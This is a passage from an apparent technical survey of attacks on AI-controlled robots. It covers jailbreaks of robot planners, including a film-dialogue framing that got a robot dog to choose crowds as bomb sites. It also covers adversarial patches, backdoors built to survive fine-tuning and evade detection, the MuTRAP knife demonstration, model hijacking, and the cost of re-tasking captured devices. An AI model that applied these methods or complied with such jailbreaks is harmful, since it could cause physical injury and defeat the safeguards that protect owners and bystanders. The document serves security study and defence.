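The team tested RoboPAIR with three levels of access. They had full access, including the weights, to Dolphins, a self-driving model from NVIDIA, and partial knowledge of a wheeled Jackal robot that used GPT-4o as its planner. They could reach the third target, a Unitree Go2 robot dog with GPT-3.5, only by speaking to it. RoboPAIR often succeeded in 100% of attempts. But no car moved in the Dolphins test, in which the team used seven short video clips and asked for dangerous driving plans. Robey and colleagues describe the Go2 attack as the first successful jailbreak of a commercial robot.

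Those models are old now, and there is little evidence on how robots with newer ones compare. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, June 2026) describes tests in which robots easily refused direct orders to hurt someone. They complied when Barez and his colleagues presented the request as dialogue for a film, and a commercial robot dog picked out crowds as places to put an explosive device. Barez names no models and gives no success rates, so his article shows that some robots still have the weakness, but not whether it has become rarer.

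A verbal refusal is not enough to make a robot safe. BadRobot, an earlier study cited by Liu and colleagues, found that a model's refusals in conversation do not reliably match its actions. Newer defences therefore tend to operate outside the model. For example, a plan checker compares each plan with safety rules before the robot moves.

### Images and sounds computed to steer a model

A model can also go wrong over a picture that contains no message at all. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate how a small change to each pixel would change what the model does, and adjust a printed pattern until it has the desired effect. Yin and Zhang (2026), in *VLAGuard*, write the altered camera image as

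$$x' = (1-m) \odot x + m \odot \delta$$

where $x$ is the original image, $\delta$ is the pattern, and $m$ is 1 for the pixels that the pattern covers and 0 elsewhere. The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The formula pastes a patch onto the image and leaves the rest alone.

A patch that works only in one photograph would be useless in a kitchen, where the arm moves and the light changes. So the attacker looks for the pattern that works best on average:

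$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta \in C} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[\mathcal{L}(\xi(x'), u)\right]$$

Here $\xi$ is a random change in angle, size, lighting or camera noise, $C$ is the set of colours a printer can produce, and $u$ is the owner's instruction. $\mathcal{L}$ is a score that falls as the patch does more of what the attacker wants.

How that score is calculated determines what the attack can achieve. To choose its next movement, a VLA gives each part of the image a weight, called attention. For the scissors task, most of the weight should go to the gripper, the scissors and the drawer handle. Yin and Zhang's score rewards a patch for drawing attention to itself, which leaves the model without the exact positions it needs. It also rewards disrupting how the model represents the image and matches it to the instruction. The score doesn't specify where the arm should go instead.

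In simulation, OpenVLA, a VLA that anyone can download, failed in 100% of attempts with the patch in view. Yin and Zhang then trained the model's vision encoder to keep its attention on the task, which cut the failure rate to 25.9% without slowing the model. They also ran 2,000 trials on real robots. With the patch present, the robots completed 23.0% of tasks before this training and 67.4% after it. That is a large improvement, but an arm that fails a third of its tasks still isn't useful, even if some of those failures had nothing to do with the patch.

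The attacker in these tests had full access to the model and to any defence. That is realistic for an open model, but less so for a model whose maker keeps the weights on its own servers. If the weights are stored on the robots instead, someone who copied them from one robot could compute patches for all the others that use the same model.

An attacker can have far more control over a robot's movements than Yin and Zhang's patch gives. Many VLAs, including OpenVLA, produce movements as tokens, the same units in which a language model writes text, so a method that forces a chatbot to write a chosen word can also force a robot's model to output a chosen movement. In *Adversarial Attacks on Robotic Vision Language Action Models* (2025), Eliot Jones and colleagues computed strings of text and added them to the owner's instruction once, at the start of a task. They report that these strings could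 produce any movement available to the models they tested, and that the effect often lasted for many steps.

Complete control over the next movement, which sounds close to a takeover, required demanding conditions. The attacker needed the model's weights and a way to insert text into the instruction. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) also notes that such computed additions often work for only one input, so the attacker has to start again when the request changes. It lists this attack among those that researchers had not tried on a real robot.

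The same approach could in principle produce a sound that steers a model which listens directly, without converting speech to text first.

### Backdoors planted in training

A backdoor is already in the weights when the robot arrives. To plant one, the attacker trains the model on two sets of examples at once. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, write the quantity that training tries to reduce as

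$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}\left[\ell(f(x), y)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{poison}}\left[\ell(f(x'), y^*)\right]$$

The first term measures how far the model's movement $f(x)$ is from the correct movement $y$ in ordinary scenes. The second measures how far it is from the attacker's chosen movement $y^*$ in scenes $x'$ that contain the trigger, such as a blue mug on the table. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts. The first term keeps the model doing its normal job well, so someone who tests it without the mug sees nothing wrong.

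In robotics, an attacker could do this through the recorded demonstrations and trained models that hobbyists and researchers share and others build on. Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, examined the trust that this sharing involves. They trained SmolVLA, a small open model, for a real pick-and-place task with three proportions of poisoned examples. A few such examples were enough to plant a trigger word that disabled the robot. An attacker could therefore contribute poisoned data that somebody else uses for training, without needing access to the model or the robot.

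An, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *FlowHijack*, consider an attacker who takes an open model, trains a backdoor into it and publishes the result as an improved version. Their target was π0, a VLA that generates movements by a process called flow matching. The model starts from random numbers $\varepsilon$ and shifts them, little by little, until they form a chunk of actions $A$. The path between the two is

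$$A^\tau = \tau A + (1-\tau)\varepsilon$$

with $\tau$ running from 0 to 1, and what the model learns is the direction to move in at each point. FlowHijack changes that direction only near the start, and only when the trigger is in view. The later steps carry the small initial error through to the finished movement.

One version sends the robot to a fixed pose. Another adds a constant small offset, so that the gripper just misses what it reaches for, which looks like ordinary clumsiness. An upside-down cup, a potted plant in the background, or a person wearing a watch can serve as the trigger. In simulation, the offset version with the cup made 64% to 100% of tasks fail, depending on the set of tasks. Without the trigger, the altered model's success rate was at most 2.4 percentage points below that of the untouched model. In tests on one set of tasks, the attack rarely took effect when the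 cup stood upright or lay on its side, so a household could own the cup for months before it set off the attack.

An and colleagues had found words less promising as triggers. In their preliminary tests, VLAs responded mainly to visual input, and an attacker cannot easily insert a word into an owner's request. But Bühler and Schutera's trigger word worked on a real robot, so whether a word works as a trigger probably depends on the model and its training.

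### Whether further training removes the backdoor

Few makers use a downloaded model unchanged. The maker of the kitchen arm would train the model further on demonstrations from its own arm, and might hope that clean examples would overwrite a backdoor.

An and colleagues gave their fixed-pose version up to 10,000 steps of further training on clean data, which only partly removed the trigger's effect. With the trigger present, the failure rate fell from 100% to 67.7% in one set of simulated tasks and from 73.3% to 55.6% in another. The first 1,000 steps made almost no difference.

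Zhou and colleagues designed their backdoor, INFUSE, to survive further training. They first measured how much each part of a VLA changes during that training. The parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that handle the robot's own position and produce its movements, so the researchers planted the backdoor only in the parts that barely change. After further training on clean data in simulation, the attack on OpenVLA succeeded 95.3% of the time, compared with 42.2% when they spread the backdoor over the whole model and 10.8% when they put it in the parts that change most.

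| Model and setting, after clean further training | BadVLA, an earlier backdoor | INFUSE |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulation | 31.7% | 95.3% |
| π0.5, simulation | 45.2% | 85.9% |
| SpatialVLA, simulation | 39.4% | 91.7% |
| OpenVLA, real arm | 36.6% | 79.8% |

The figures for INFUSE and FlowHijack are not directly comparable. An and colleagues count the share of tasks that fail with the trigger present. Zhou and colleagues use a formula that compares the attacked model with a clean one:

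$$\text{score} = \min\left(1,\ \frac{b_0}{n_0}\left(1 - \frac{b_1}{n_1}\right)\right)$$

Here $b$ is the share of tasks that the backdoored model completes, and $n$ is the share that the clean model completes. The subscript 1 means the trigger is in view, and 0 means it is not. An attack scores highly if the trigger ruins the model's performance but the model otherwise performs normally.

The real arm shows why this matters. With the trigger object on the table, the clean model succeeded at knocking over an object 45% of the time, and the backdoored model 8% of the time. Without the trigger, the clean model succeeded 46% of the time and the backdoored model 44%. The formula gives $(1 - 8/45) \times 44/46$, or about 79%. But averaged over three tasks, even the clean model succeeded only 29.3% of the time, so an owner would have seen the robot fail in most attempts anyway. The backdoor clearly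 also worked on hardware, but the simulated results are better evidence of what it would do to a robot that normally works.

Simple countermeasures did little against INFUSE. Compressing the camera images heavily, adding noise to them, or resetting up to a fifth of the model's components still left its success rate above 87% in simulation.

### What a signature on the weights proves

Makers can digitally sign a model file by computing a short fingerprint of it and signing that fingerprint with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. On the kitchen arm, this check could detect that an intruder with root access had replaced the model.

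A signature does not show what the model will do when somebody turns a cup upside down. In Zhou and colleagues' scenario, the attacker changes the base model before anyone distributes it, so an honest company could sign the backdoored file and every later signature check would pass. In An and colleagues' scenario, the attacker is the publisher and can sign the file. The arm's maker then trains the model further and signs the new weights under its own name, along with the backdoor if it survived the training.

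Testing the model's behaviour cannot rule out a hidden trigger, because the tester does not know what the trigger is and there are too many possible objects, words and arrangements to try them all. Records of where the training data and the base model came from would help by reducing the number of people who could have planted one. Zhou and colleagues call for audits before a model is distributed, and suggest looking for components that change unusually little during further training.

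### The robot with the knife at IROS 2026

In October 2026, a demonstration connected with IROS, a large robotics conference, drew press attention. Koetsier (2026) reported in *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario* that a hacked robot stabbed a "human" hand with a knife after hearing a single word, and that the method worked almost 100% of the time across various robot models.

The research behind the story is MuTRAP, by Al Nahian and colleagues. It used a backdoor attack, and nobody broke into a robot. The machine was an industrial arm on a wheeled base, with a camera overhead, rather than a humanoid, and the knife and the hand were toys.

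Their robot used a language model as its planner. Companies often keep such a model on a central server and leave its weights unchanged. To adapt it to a kitchen or a hospital, they train a small set of extra numbers, called a soft prompt, and place it in front of each request. If $P$ is the soft prompt and $x$ is the request, the plan is

$$y = F(P \oplus x)$$

where $F$ is the central model and $\oplus$ means joining one to the other. Al Nahian and colleagues poisoned the training of $P$. The attacker they have in mind either supplies the training examples for the robot's job or has access to the place where the training happens, and has no access to the robot's hardware or to $F$. An inspection of the central model would find nothing, because nobody has changed it. The missing check was on the small add-on and the examples that produced it.

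When the request contained an invented trigger word, the soft prompt steered the planner to a harmful plan. In the demonstration, somebody asked the robot to serve an apple and included the trigger word. The robot found the apple, put it on the cutting board, found the knife, gripped it and cut the toy hand. *Demo Videos of MuTRAP*, from the same team, shows this sort of run and a harmless one on the same hardware.

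The near-100% figure refers to the models' written plans. Al Nahian and colleagues tested seven language models, from the old GPT-2 Large to versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek with up to 8 billion parameters. With a trigger word present, between 97.3% and 100% of the harmful steps appeared in the plans. They give no success rate for the physical robot, so the demonstration shows that a robot can carry out such a plan, but not how often it would. They did not test any of the large commercial models that a maker might use as a planner today.

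Koetsier is right that the backdoor would be hard to notice. Without a trigger, harmful steps almost never appeared in the plans. The team could also plant up to 20 triggers in one soft prompt, which makes the backdoor harder to find with detection methods that look for a single suspicious word. When they picked ten trigger words by hand, random other words set off the backdoor up to 71.6% of the time. With words chosen by optimisation, this fell to 2.5%.

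An attacker still has to get the word into a request, either by speaking to the robot or by getting someone else to. This is awkward to do in a particular household, but less so in a shop or hospital corridor, where anyone may talk to the robot.

### A wrong movement or a new goal

Whether a captured model could do other work depends largely on whether the attacker can give it a new goal or can only cause a wrong movement, such as missing the scissors. A model with a new goal would keep working toward it. If somebody moved the letters it was meant to read, it would look for them, and if the drawer was locked, it might try another way in.

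In most of these experiments, the attack causes wrong movements. Yin and Zhang's patch makes tasks fail. FlowHijack can impose a fixed pose or a constant offset, but An and colleagues measure its success by failed tasks, and Zhou and colleagues in effect do the same for INFUSE. Zhou and colleagues also say that their method relies on fixed triggers and fixed behaviours. Jones and colleagues go further by letting the attacker choose the movement. The attacker still has to know which movements would achieve anything, because the arm will not adjust if the scissors are somewhere else.

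CHAI changes a decision, such as where to land or which car to follow, and the vehicle's own software then carries it out. This can be more useful to an attacker than dictating a movement, because the drone will handle wind and obstacles as it flies to the wrong roof. But the drone is still doing its ordinary job, based on one wrong decision. The MuTRAP robot performed several harmful steps in order, which looks more like pursuing a goal. However, the attacker had fixed those steps during training, and the results don't show that the robot would have found another way if the knife had been missing.

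RoboPAIR and Barez's tests come closest to giving the planner a new goal, because the planner accepts a stranger's task and works out how the robot should carry it out. The planners in these tests take requests in ordinary language, which makes the attack both possible and useful. But RoboPAIR scores only the model's answer to one request, so a 100% success rate means that the model agreed and wrote code the robot could run. It doesn't measure how long the robot would persist once something got in its way.

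## Whether a model trained for one job can be given another

Most attacks on robot models make the robot fail at its own job, which is a separate problem from giving the model a different one. Researchers first gave models a different job in 2018, using networks that sort photographs, and did so without changing any of the weights.

### An image classifier that reads digits

Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, started with classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The classifier's original task, $f$, takes a photograph and returns a label such as "ostrich". The attacker wants a different task, $g$, which takes a small image $\tilde{x}$ of a handwritten digit and returns the digit. The classifier accepts only photographs and returns only its own labels. So the attacker needs one function,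 $h_f$, to turn the digit into an acceptable input, and another, $h_g$, to turn the resulting label back into a digit:

$$h_g(f(h_f(\tilde{x};\theta))) = g(\tilde{x})$$

Here $\theta$ is a set of numbers that the attacker adjusts until the equation holds for nearly every digit. Elsayed and colleagues call it an adversarial program. In their experiment it was a patterned frame, which worked as follows:

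1. The attacker puts the digit, 28 pixels square, in the middle of a much larger image.
2. The frame fills the rest of the image, with the same pattern for every digit.
3. The classifier labels the whole image as if it were an ordinary photograph.
4. The attacker looks the label up in a list, in which ten ImageNet labels stand for the ten digits.

The list is arbitrary. In a similar test, where the classifier counted squares, "white shark" meant three and "ostrich" meant ten.

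Finding the pattern takes most of the work. The attacker runs the classifier on many digits whose values they know, and uses its weights to calculate how each pixel of the frame should change to make the right label more likely:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta}\left(-\log P(\ell_y \mid X_\theta) + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2\right)$$

$X_\theta$ is the image with the digit and the frame, $\ell_y$ is the label that stands for the digit $y$, and $P$ is the probability the classifier gives that label. The second term discourages patterns that work only on the practice digits. Once the attacker has the pattern, they only have to paste new digits into it, and the classifier does nearly all the computing.

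| Network | Digits | Small photographs of ten kinds of object | Digits, with an untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 97.5% | 69.1% | 45.4% |
| Inception V4 | 96.5% | 66.8% | 18.6% |
| Inception ResNet V2 | 97.4% | 67.2% | 11.4% |
| ResNet V2 152 | 95.3% | 62.1% | 10.3% |
| ResNet V2 101 | 96.6% | 63.0% | 17.6% |
| ResNet V2 50 | 95.0% | 58.6% | 93.3% |

These are accuracies on images that the attacker had not used to compute the frame, and guessing would give 10%. Five of the six untrained networks, which had random weights, did badly, which suggests that the attack uses something the classifier learned from photographs. But the sixth reached 93.3%, and Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the others may simply have been hard to optimise. The trained networks still got about 97% right when the team shuffled the pixels of every digit in the same way, so that it looked like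 noise. The attack therefore doesn't depend on digits looking like photographs.

A frame could not repurpose a linear model in this way, because the model's output is $v_x \cdot \tilde{x} + v_\theta \cdot \theta$, where $v_x$ and $v_\theta$ are the weights for the digit and the frame. The frame adds the same amount whatever the digit is, so it can favour one answer but cannot change how the model processes the digit. In a deep network the frame and the digit interact, so the frame can change that processing. Training a classifier to resist small malicious changes to its images, a common defence, made almost no difference to the attack.

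The method has severe limits as a way to take over an AI for other work. The attacker needs the classifier's weights, a collection of labelled digits, and enough computing power for tens of thousands of training steps. Anyone with these could train their own digit reader. The new task can have no more answers than the classifier has labels, and on some networks accuracy fell well below about 70% when the task was harder than reading digits. The attack also gives no access to the computer that runs the classifier.

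Using the kitchen arm for another job would be slower than using a cheap phone, because an intruder would have to insert a frame into the camera images and read the answers from the arm's movements. A movement to the left, for example, might mean "seven".

### A second job hidden in the training data

An attacker who can contribute to a model's training data can give the model a second job without knowing its weights. *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models* (Salem, Backes and Zhang, 2021) describes how. Suppose a company trains a model to sort pictures of faces, and some of the pictures come from strangers. An attacker could try to make the model read digits as well by sending in pictures of digits with face labels, but anyone who looked through the data would notice them.

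Salem and colleagues therefore built a separate network, the Camouflager, which combines an ordinary picture $x_o$ with a digit $x_h$:

$$x_c = D(E_o(x_o) \,\|\, E_h(x_h))$$

The encoders, $E_o$ and $E_h$, compress the pictures into lists of numbers, which are then joined (written $\|$), and the decoder $D$ turns the result into a new picture, $x_c$. Its pixels resemble those of the face, while the features a neural network extracts from it resemble those of the digit. The attacker contributes these pictures and waits for the company to train its model. Afterwards, they camouflage each new digit the same way, submit it, and translate the label that comes back.

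When the second job was recognising digits, the hijacked models were right more than 99% of the time. Accuracy at the original job did not fall when that job was classifying faces, and fell by less than one percentage point when it was recognising everyday objects. Accuracy was lower on harder second jobs, at 58.6% for recognising objects and 73.7% for classifying faces, again with little effect on the original job.

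The backdoors that researchers have planted in robot models are closely related to model hijacking. Salem and colleagues treat a backdoor as a special case of hijacking in which the second job always has the same answer. In other cases of hijacking, the model gives different answers to different inputs, which makes it useful for real work. But roughly speaking, the second job can't have more labels than the original one. The attacker must also be able to send pictures to the finished model and see its answers.

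The savings are also small. Salem and colleagues quote Google's prices at the time for hosting a model in Europe, which ran from $0.11 to $2.44 an hour. The other risk they describe is that the owner could be blamed for what the model does, for example if someone turned a public image classifier into a tool for identifying people in pornography.

### General models take their task from text

With a general language model, the attacker can skip all this work. In the notation of Elsayed and colleagues, $h_f$ is now a typed request, $h_g$ is reading the reply, and there is no $\theta$ to compute. The model's output isn't limited to a fixed list of labels, so it can write a summary, a program or a letter. The maker of a kitchen robot sets the model's job with standing instructions, which are also text. An intruder who controls the software around the model can replace them. Someone who can only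 speak to the robot has to find wording that makes the model disregard them, as Robey and colleagues did with robot planners.

The soft prompts that Al Nahian and colleagues poisoned fall between the two methods. Like the frame around the digit, they are trained numbers that give a model a job without changing the model. A maker who installs one is in effect reprogramming the central model with its owner's permission. An intruder who can send requests without the soft prompt should be able to use the general model.

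A robot's own model can also do unrelated work, though this depends on how its maker trained it. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a VLM with about 4 billion parameters, to control a robot, and then gave it a math problem, which it solved. When they trained the same VLM in the standard way, it began its answer sensibly and then broke down into repetitive gibberish. The comparison rests on a couple of examples, and the team was testing its own model rather than attacking someone else's robot.

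### What robot training does to a general model

Standard robot training destroys most of a vision-language model's measurable general ability. This is an example of catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task overwrites what a network learned before.

*TwinBrainVLA* (Yu, Lian and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss with POPE, a test that asks whether objects appear in a picture. Qwen3-VL scored 88.87% before robot training and 0.04% after it. Makers often try to prevent such losses by mixing ordinary questions about pictures into the robot data, but the scores still collapsed when Yu and colleagues mixed the two in equal parts.

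Other robot models show the same pattern. In *Bring Back Language to Actions*, Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026) tested models on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs. PaliGemma, a small VLM from Google, scored 53.8. The robot model π0.5, which its developers made from PaliGemma, scored 8.2, even though they had included language tasks in its training.

The most relevant test for an intruder who wants the kitchen arm to read the owner's letters is probably TextVQA, which consists of questions about writing in photographs. *Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the VLM that OpenVLA was built on scored 42.5 on this test, and OpenVLA scored 0.

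The fact that these robots follow spoken or written orders doesn't show that they understand language. Lian and colleagues compared a robot model that never received instructions with one that did. On 24 simulated tabletop tasks, the model without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time, and the model with them 47.8%. In the training data, a scene with a closed cabinet nearly always came with the order to open it, so the model could learn what to do from the picture alone. When the same scene came with several different orders, the model without instructions succeeded only 9.8% of the time, compared with 97.4% for the model with them.

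Lian and colleagues explain the result with an inequality from information theory:

$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \leq H(\ell \mid v)$$

The left side measures how much the instruction $\ell$ and the robot's action $a$ reveal about each other once the picture $v$ is known. The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the picture is known. If the instruction can be inferred from the picture, the right side is close to zero, and training does almost nothing to make the model connect words with actions. Their own training method rewards actions that reveal something about the instruction beyond what the picture shows, and they believe this is why the model could still hold a conversation.

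A robot that relies only on images is hard to re-task with words. This reliance may also be why An and colleagues found words less promising than objects as backdoor triggers.

### Merging a robot model with its original

Aissi and colleagues found a way to get much of the lost ability back without retraining either model. For each layer they subtracted the VLM's weights from the robot model's weights, which leaves the change that robot training made. They then split this change into independent parts, ordered by size, and chose how much of each part to keep:

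$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{VLM}} + \sum_{k} \alpha_k\, \sigma_k\, \mathbf{u}_k \mathbf{v}_k^{\top}$$

Each term $\sigma_k \mathbf{u}_k \mathbf{v}_k^{\top}$ is one part of the change, $\sigma_k$ is its size, and $\alpha_k$ is a number between 0 and 1. The layer is the original VLM's if every $\alpha_k$ is 0 and the robot model's if every $\alpha_k$ is 1. The team adjusted about 380,000 of these $\alpha_k$ values so that the merged model would caption pictures like the VLM and move like the robot model. This took about three hours on one H100, a powerful data-centre chip.

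| Model | VQAv2 score | Robot tasks: spatial | Robot tasks: goal | Robot tasks: object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma (the original VLM) | 53.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 8.2 | 88.0% | 90.0% | 96.0% |
| π0.5 merged with PaliGemma | 48.7 | 89.3% | 88.1% | 93.3% |
| π0-FAST, another robot model made from PaliGemma | 9.9 | 70.0% | 82.0% | 88.0% |
| π0-FAST merged with PaliGemma | 28.9 | 61.2% | 73.1% | 79.8% |

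The robot tasks came from LIBERO and took place only in simulation. Cruder mixtures failed. When the team blended PaliGemma with the robot model, π0-FAST, using the same ratio for every weight (70% from π0-FAST), the resulting model could not complete any of the robot tasks.

The merged π0.5's score of 48.7 is good evidence that one set of weights can both answer questions and control a robot, but it isn't evidence that the ability to answer questions survived in π0.5 itself. The merging formula starts from $\theta_{\text{VLM}}$, the original weights. If every $\alpha_k$ were 0, the "merged" model would simply be PaliGemma and would score 53.8, regardless of what π0.5 had retained. The experiment came fairly close to this, because $\alpha_k$ was zero for the 200 largest parts of the change in each set of weights, so merging completely undid the biggest effects of robot training.

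Merging also offers little to an intruder, because it requires the weights of the original VLM, and anyone who has those can already run the VLM. PaliGemma, Qwen3-VL and many other base models are free to download, so an intruder who wants a model to summarise letters can install one of them. An intruder might prefer a merged model if they wanted one program that could both talk and move the arm, but running the two models side by side would do nearly as well.

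This argument fails if the maker built its VLA on a secret VLM. The intruder then has no original weights to merge, and the copied robot model may be their only way to get any part of the VLM. How much of the VLM remains in the robot model therefore matters a great deal to such a maker.

### What a score near zero measures

A model's test score can fall to zero because it no longer knows the answers, or because it no longer gives them in a form the test accepts. POPE's questions are yes-or-no, so guessing would score about half, but Qwen3-VL scored 0.04% after robot training. The model had probably mostly stopped giving usable answers. If so, the score is weak evidence about whether it still recognised the objects.

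Hancock and colleagues report similarly odd results. MolmoAct, a robot model trained on a mixture of robot and ordinary data, scored 58.7 on questions about scanned documents but only 2.0 on multiple-choice questions about science diagrams, where guessing would give around 25. OpenVLA scored 0 on the English version of MMBench, a general test of picture understanding, but 43.0 on the Chinese version, where its original VLM had scored 55.7. The scoring probably failed to recognise OpenVLA's answers on the English version, since robot training could hardly have erased what the model knew in English and spared it in Chinese. A single strange figure could also be a mistake.

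π0.5 also seems to keep some of its ability to describe images. When asked to describe a scene, it can't form a sentence, but some of its words fit the picture. Aissi and colleagues give examples such as "Kitchen pan", "Robot" and the word "Wood" repeated over and over.

Lian and colleagues cite an explanation from an earlier study, ChatVLA, which calls this "spurious forgetting". According to ChatVLA, robot training damages the links between images and words, and the demands of control and understanding also interfere with each other. If the damaged links are the main problem, much of the underlying knowledge may still be in the weights.

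Measuring how quickly the robot model relearns the ability would be a better test than asking it questions. A researcher could train the robot model briefly on ordinary questions about pictures, without using the original VLM's weights, and give the same training to a network of the same design that had never been a VLM. If the robot model learned much faster, the ability had survived in some form. Aissi et al. and Yu et al. measured how much ability the models lost, but not how quickly they could relearn it.

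A model's weights are only weak evidence of whether it can be given another job. Aissi and colleagues compared the weights of the VLM and its robot versions by cosine similarity, where 1 means that two sets of weights point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated. The similarity was about 0.80 to 0.85 in the earliest layers and 0.65 to 0.70 in the deepest, so robot training changed the model a great deal but left it clearly related to the original. Further training on the maker's own robot arm would probably not change the similarity much, since Zhou and colleagues found that such training hardly alters the parts that process images and language.

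Some of the original VLM's layers may also be missing, as in GR00T N1.7. An intruder who copied such a model would have to make up for the missing layers as well as for any forgetting.

The value of a secret robot model to a thief would depend on how quickly it could relearn. If a few thousand examples were enough, the thief would get a good part of the maker's VLM as well as the robot skills. If relearning took as much data and computing as the original training, the thief would have little more than a robot controller.

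### Robots that keep their general abilities

Forgetting happens to make a model somewhat harder to re-task, but makers have good reason to prevent that forgetting, because a robot that understands more also works better in unfamiliar situations.

TwinBrainVLA, the design of Yu and colleagues, uses two copies of the same VLM. They froze one copy, so that training could not change it, and trained the other to control the robot. The two communicate through attention, the mechanism by which a language model decides which parts of its input to use. Attention compares a query with a set of keys and collects the values that go with them. In each layer, the controller uses keys and values from both copies:

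$$K_{\text{joint}} = [K_L ; K_R], \qquad V_{\text{joint}} = [V_L ; V_R]$$

$L$ is the frozen general copy and $R$ is the controller. The general copy uses only its own keys and values, and it loses nothing it had learned because training cannot change its weights. In simulation, the robot completed 64.5% of tasks with the general copy and 55.2% without it. When the team let the general copy change during training, the robot completed 58.8%. A real arm picked up a block of an unfamiliar colour in 15 of 30 attempts with the general copy and in 9 of 30 without it.

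An intruder with root access to such a robot could presumably run the frozen copy on its own, with all the abilities it had before it was put in the robot. But Yu and colleagues used Qwen models that anyone can download, so taking the copy from a robot would again give the intruder no general abilities that they couldn't get by downloading the model.

Hancock and colleagues kept a single model and changed what it had to learn. Their system, VLM2VLA, describes movements in plain words and numbers, such as moving forward by 4.2 centimetres, so robot data looks more like the text that the model already knows. They trained it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights $W$ alone and learns a small correction, the product of two narrow matrices:

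$$W' = W + BA$$

The resulting model kept over 85% of the original model's performance on tests of picture understanding. On questions about scanned documents it scored 78.4, close to the original's 80.6. An arm with this model could probably read the owner's letters if someone asked it to.

The retained knowledge also affected what the robot could do physically. In one test, the arm had to pick up whatever lay above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character who did not appear in the robot data. VLM2VLA succeeded in 60% of attempts. A version that wrote its movements in arbitrary symbols succeeded in 30%, although LoRA had preserved its general knowledge about equally well. So a model may use its knowledge in conversation but use it less well, or not at all, when controlling the arm. An intruder who tested only the conversation or only the arm could misjudge what the model could do.

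VLM2VLA is still far from a practical product. It typically took about six seconds to produce each set of movements, and it could move the gripper but not turn it. LangForce has no such delay, but its general abilities are narrower. Lian and colleagues warn that it may still lose some of its ability to discuss pictures, though it can converse in text as before.

### What an intruder would find in each design

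| What the arm uses | Unrelated work the model could do | How the intruder would get it |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Small tasks with a fixed set of answers | Compute a pattern from the weights, or poison the training data |
| VLA trained in the standard way | Very little on request, and an unknown amount after retraining | Retrain it, or merge it with its original VLM |
| VLA trained to keep its language | Text tasks, and in some cases questions about pictures | Send it a request |
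| Controller with an intact VLM beside it | Nearly anything the VLM could do before | Send requests to the VLM directly |
| Controller with a planner in the cloud | Whatever the planner's provider permits | Use the login stored on the arm |

The model on the arm is therefore quite easy to re-task if its maker has kept it general. But if the base model is public, an intruder gains almost no general ability from copying the model on the arm, however much it has retained. A maker with a secret base model has more to lose from an intact VLM on the arm than from an ordinary VLA, because the intruder could copy the VLM in working order and would not have to wonder what could be relearned.

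A cloud planner does not have to produce motor commands, so it can avoid the forgetting that comes with robot training. It can also be much larger than a model that fits on the arm. But the intruder loses access when the provider cancels the login. And since Gemini Robotics ER 2 is open to developers, an intruder who reaches it through a captured arm gets a service they could have signed up for themselves, but under someone else's name.

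## What a captured device offers an attacker

Besides its model, a captured kitchen arm gives an intruder a computer, a view of somebody's home, access to a private network and a gripper. How much the intruder gains from each depends mostly on whether they could get the same thing more easily elsewhere.

### The computer

With root access, an intruder could install a language model on the arm and use it to write, say, fraudulent emails. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the computer has to read the weights from memory again for each one. This limits how fast it can write a single text:

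$$\text{tokens per second} \leq \frac{B}{S}$$

$B$ is the memory bandwidth, the amount of data the computer can read from memory each second, and $S$ is the size of the weights it reads for each token. If a computer reads 200 gigabytes a second and must read 4 gigabytes of weights for each token, it can produce at most 50 tokens a second.

The computer also has to do arithmetic with the weights. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the time per token as whichever of the two jobs takes longer:

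$$t = \max\left(\frac{pN}{B},\ \frac{2Nb}{C}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $p$ is the number of bytes per parameter, $b$ is the number of texts the computer writes at once, and $C$ is the number of operations it can do per second. A model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, has 4 gigabytes of weights. NVIDIA's datasheet for the IGX T5000, an industrial robot computer, gives a memory bandwidth of 273 gigabytes a second, so reading the weights once takes about 15 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one text would take about 0.04 milliseconds at the speed that *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) lists for the closely related Jetson Thor, so the processor would spend nearly all its time waiting for memory.

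The table applies the limit to several computers, with bandwidths from NVIDIA, *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* and *Memory Bandwidth, Not FLOPs* (2026). The larger model has 70 billion parameters and is compressed in the same way.

| Computer | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Limit with 4 GB of weights | Limit with 35 GB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano, a small module | 68 | 17 tokens/s | Does not fit |
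| Jetson AGX Orin, an older robot computer | 204.8 | 51 tokens/s | 6 tokens/s |
| IGX T5000, a current robot computer | 273 | 68 tokens/s | 8 tokens/s |
| H100, a data-centre chip | 3,350 | 838 tokens/s | 96 tokens/s |
| B100, a newer data-centre chip | 8,000 | 2,000 tokens/s | 229 tokens/s |

The Orin Nano stands in for a cheap appliance chip here, but a household vacuum may well have something slower.

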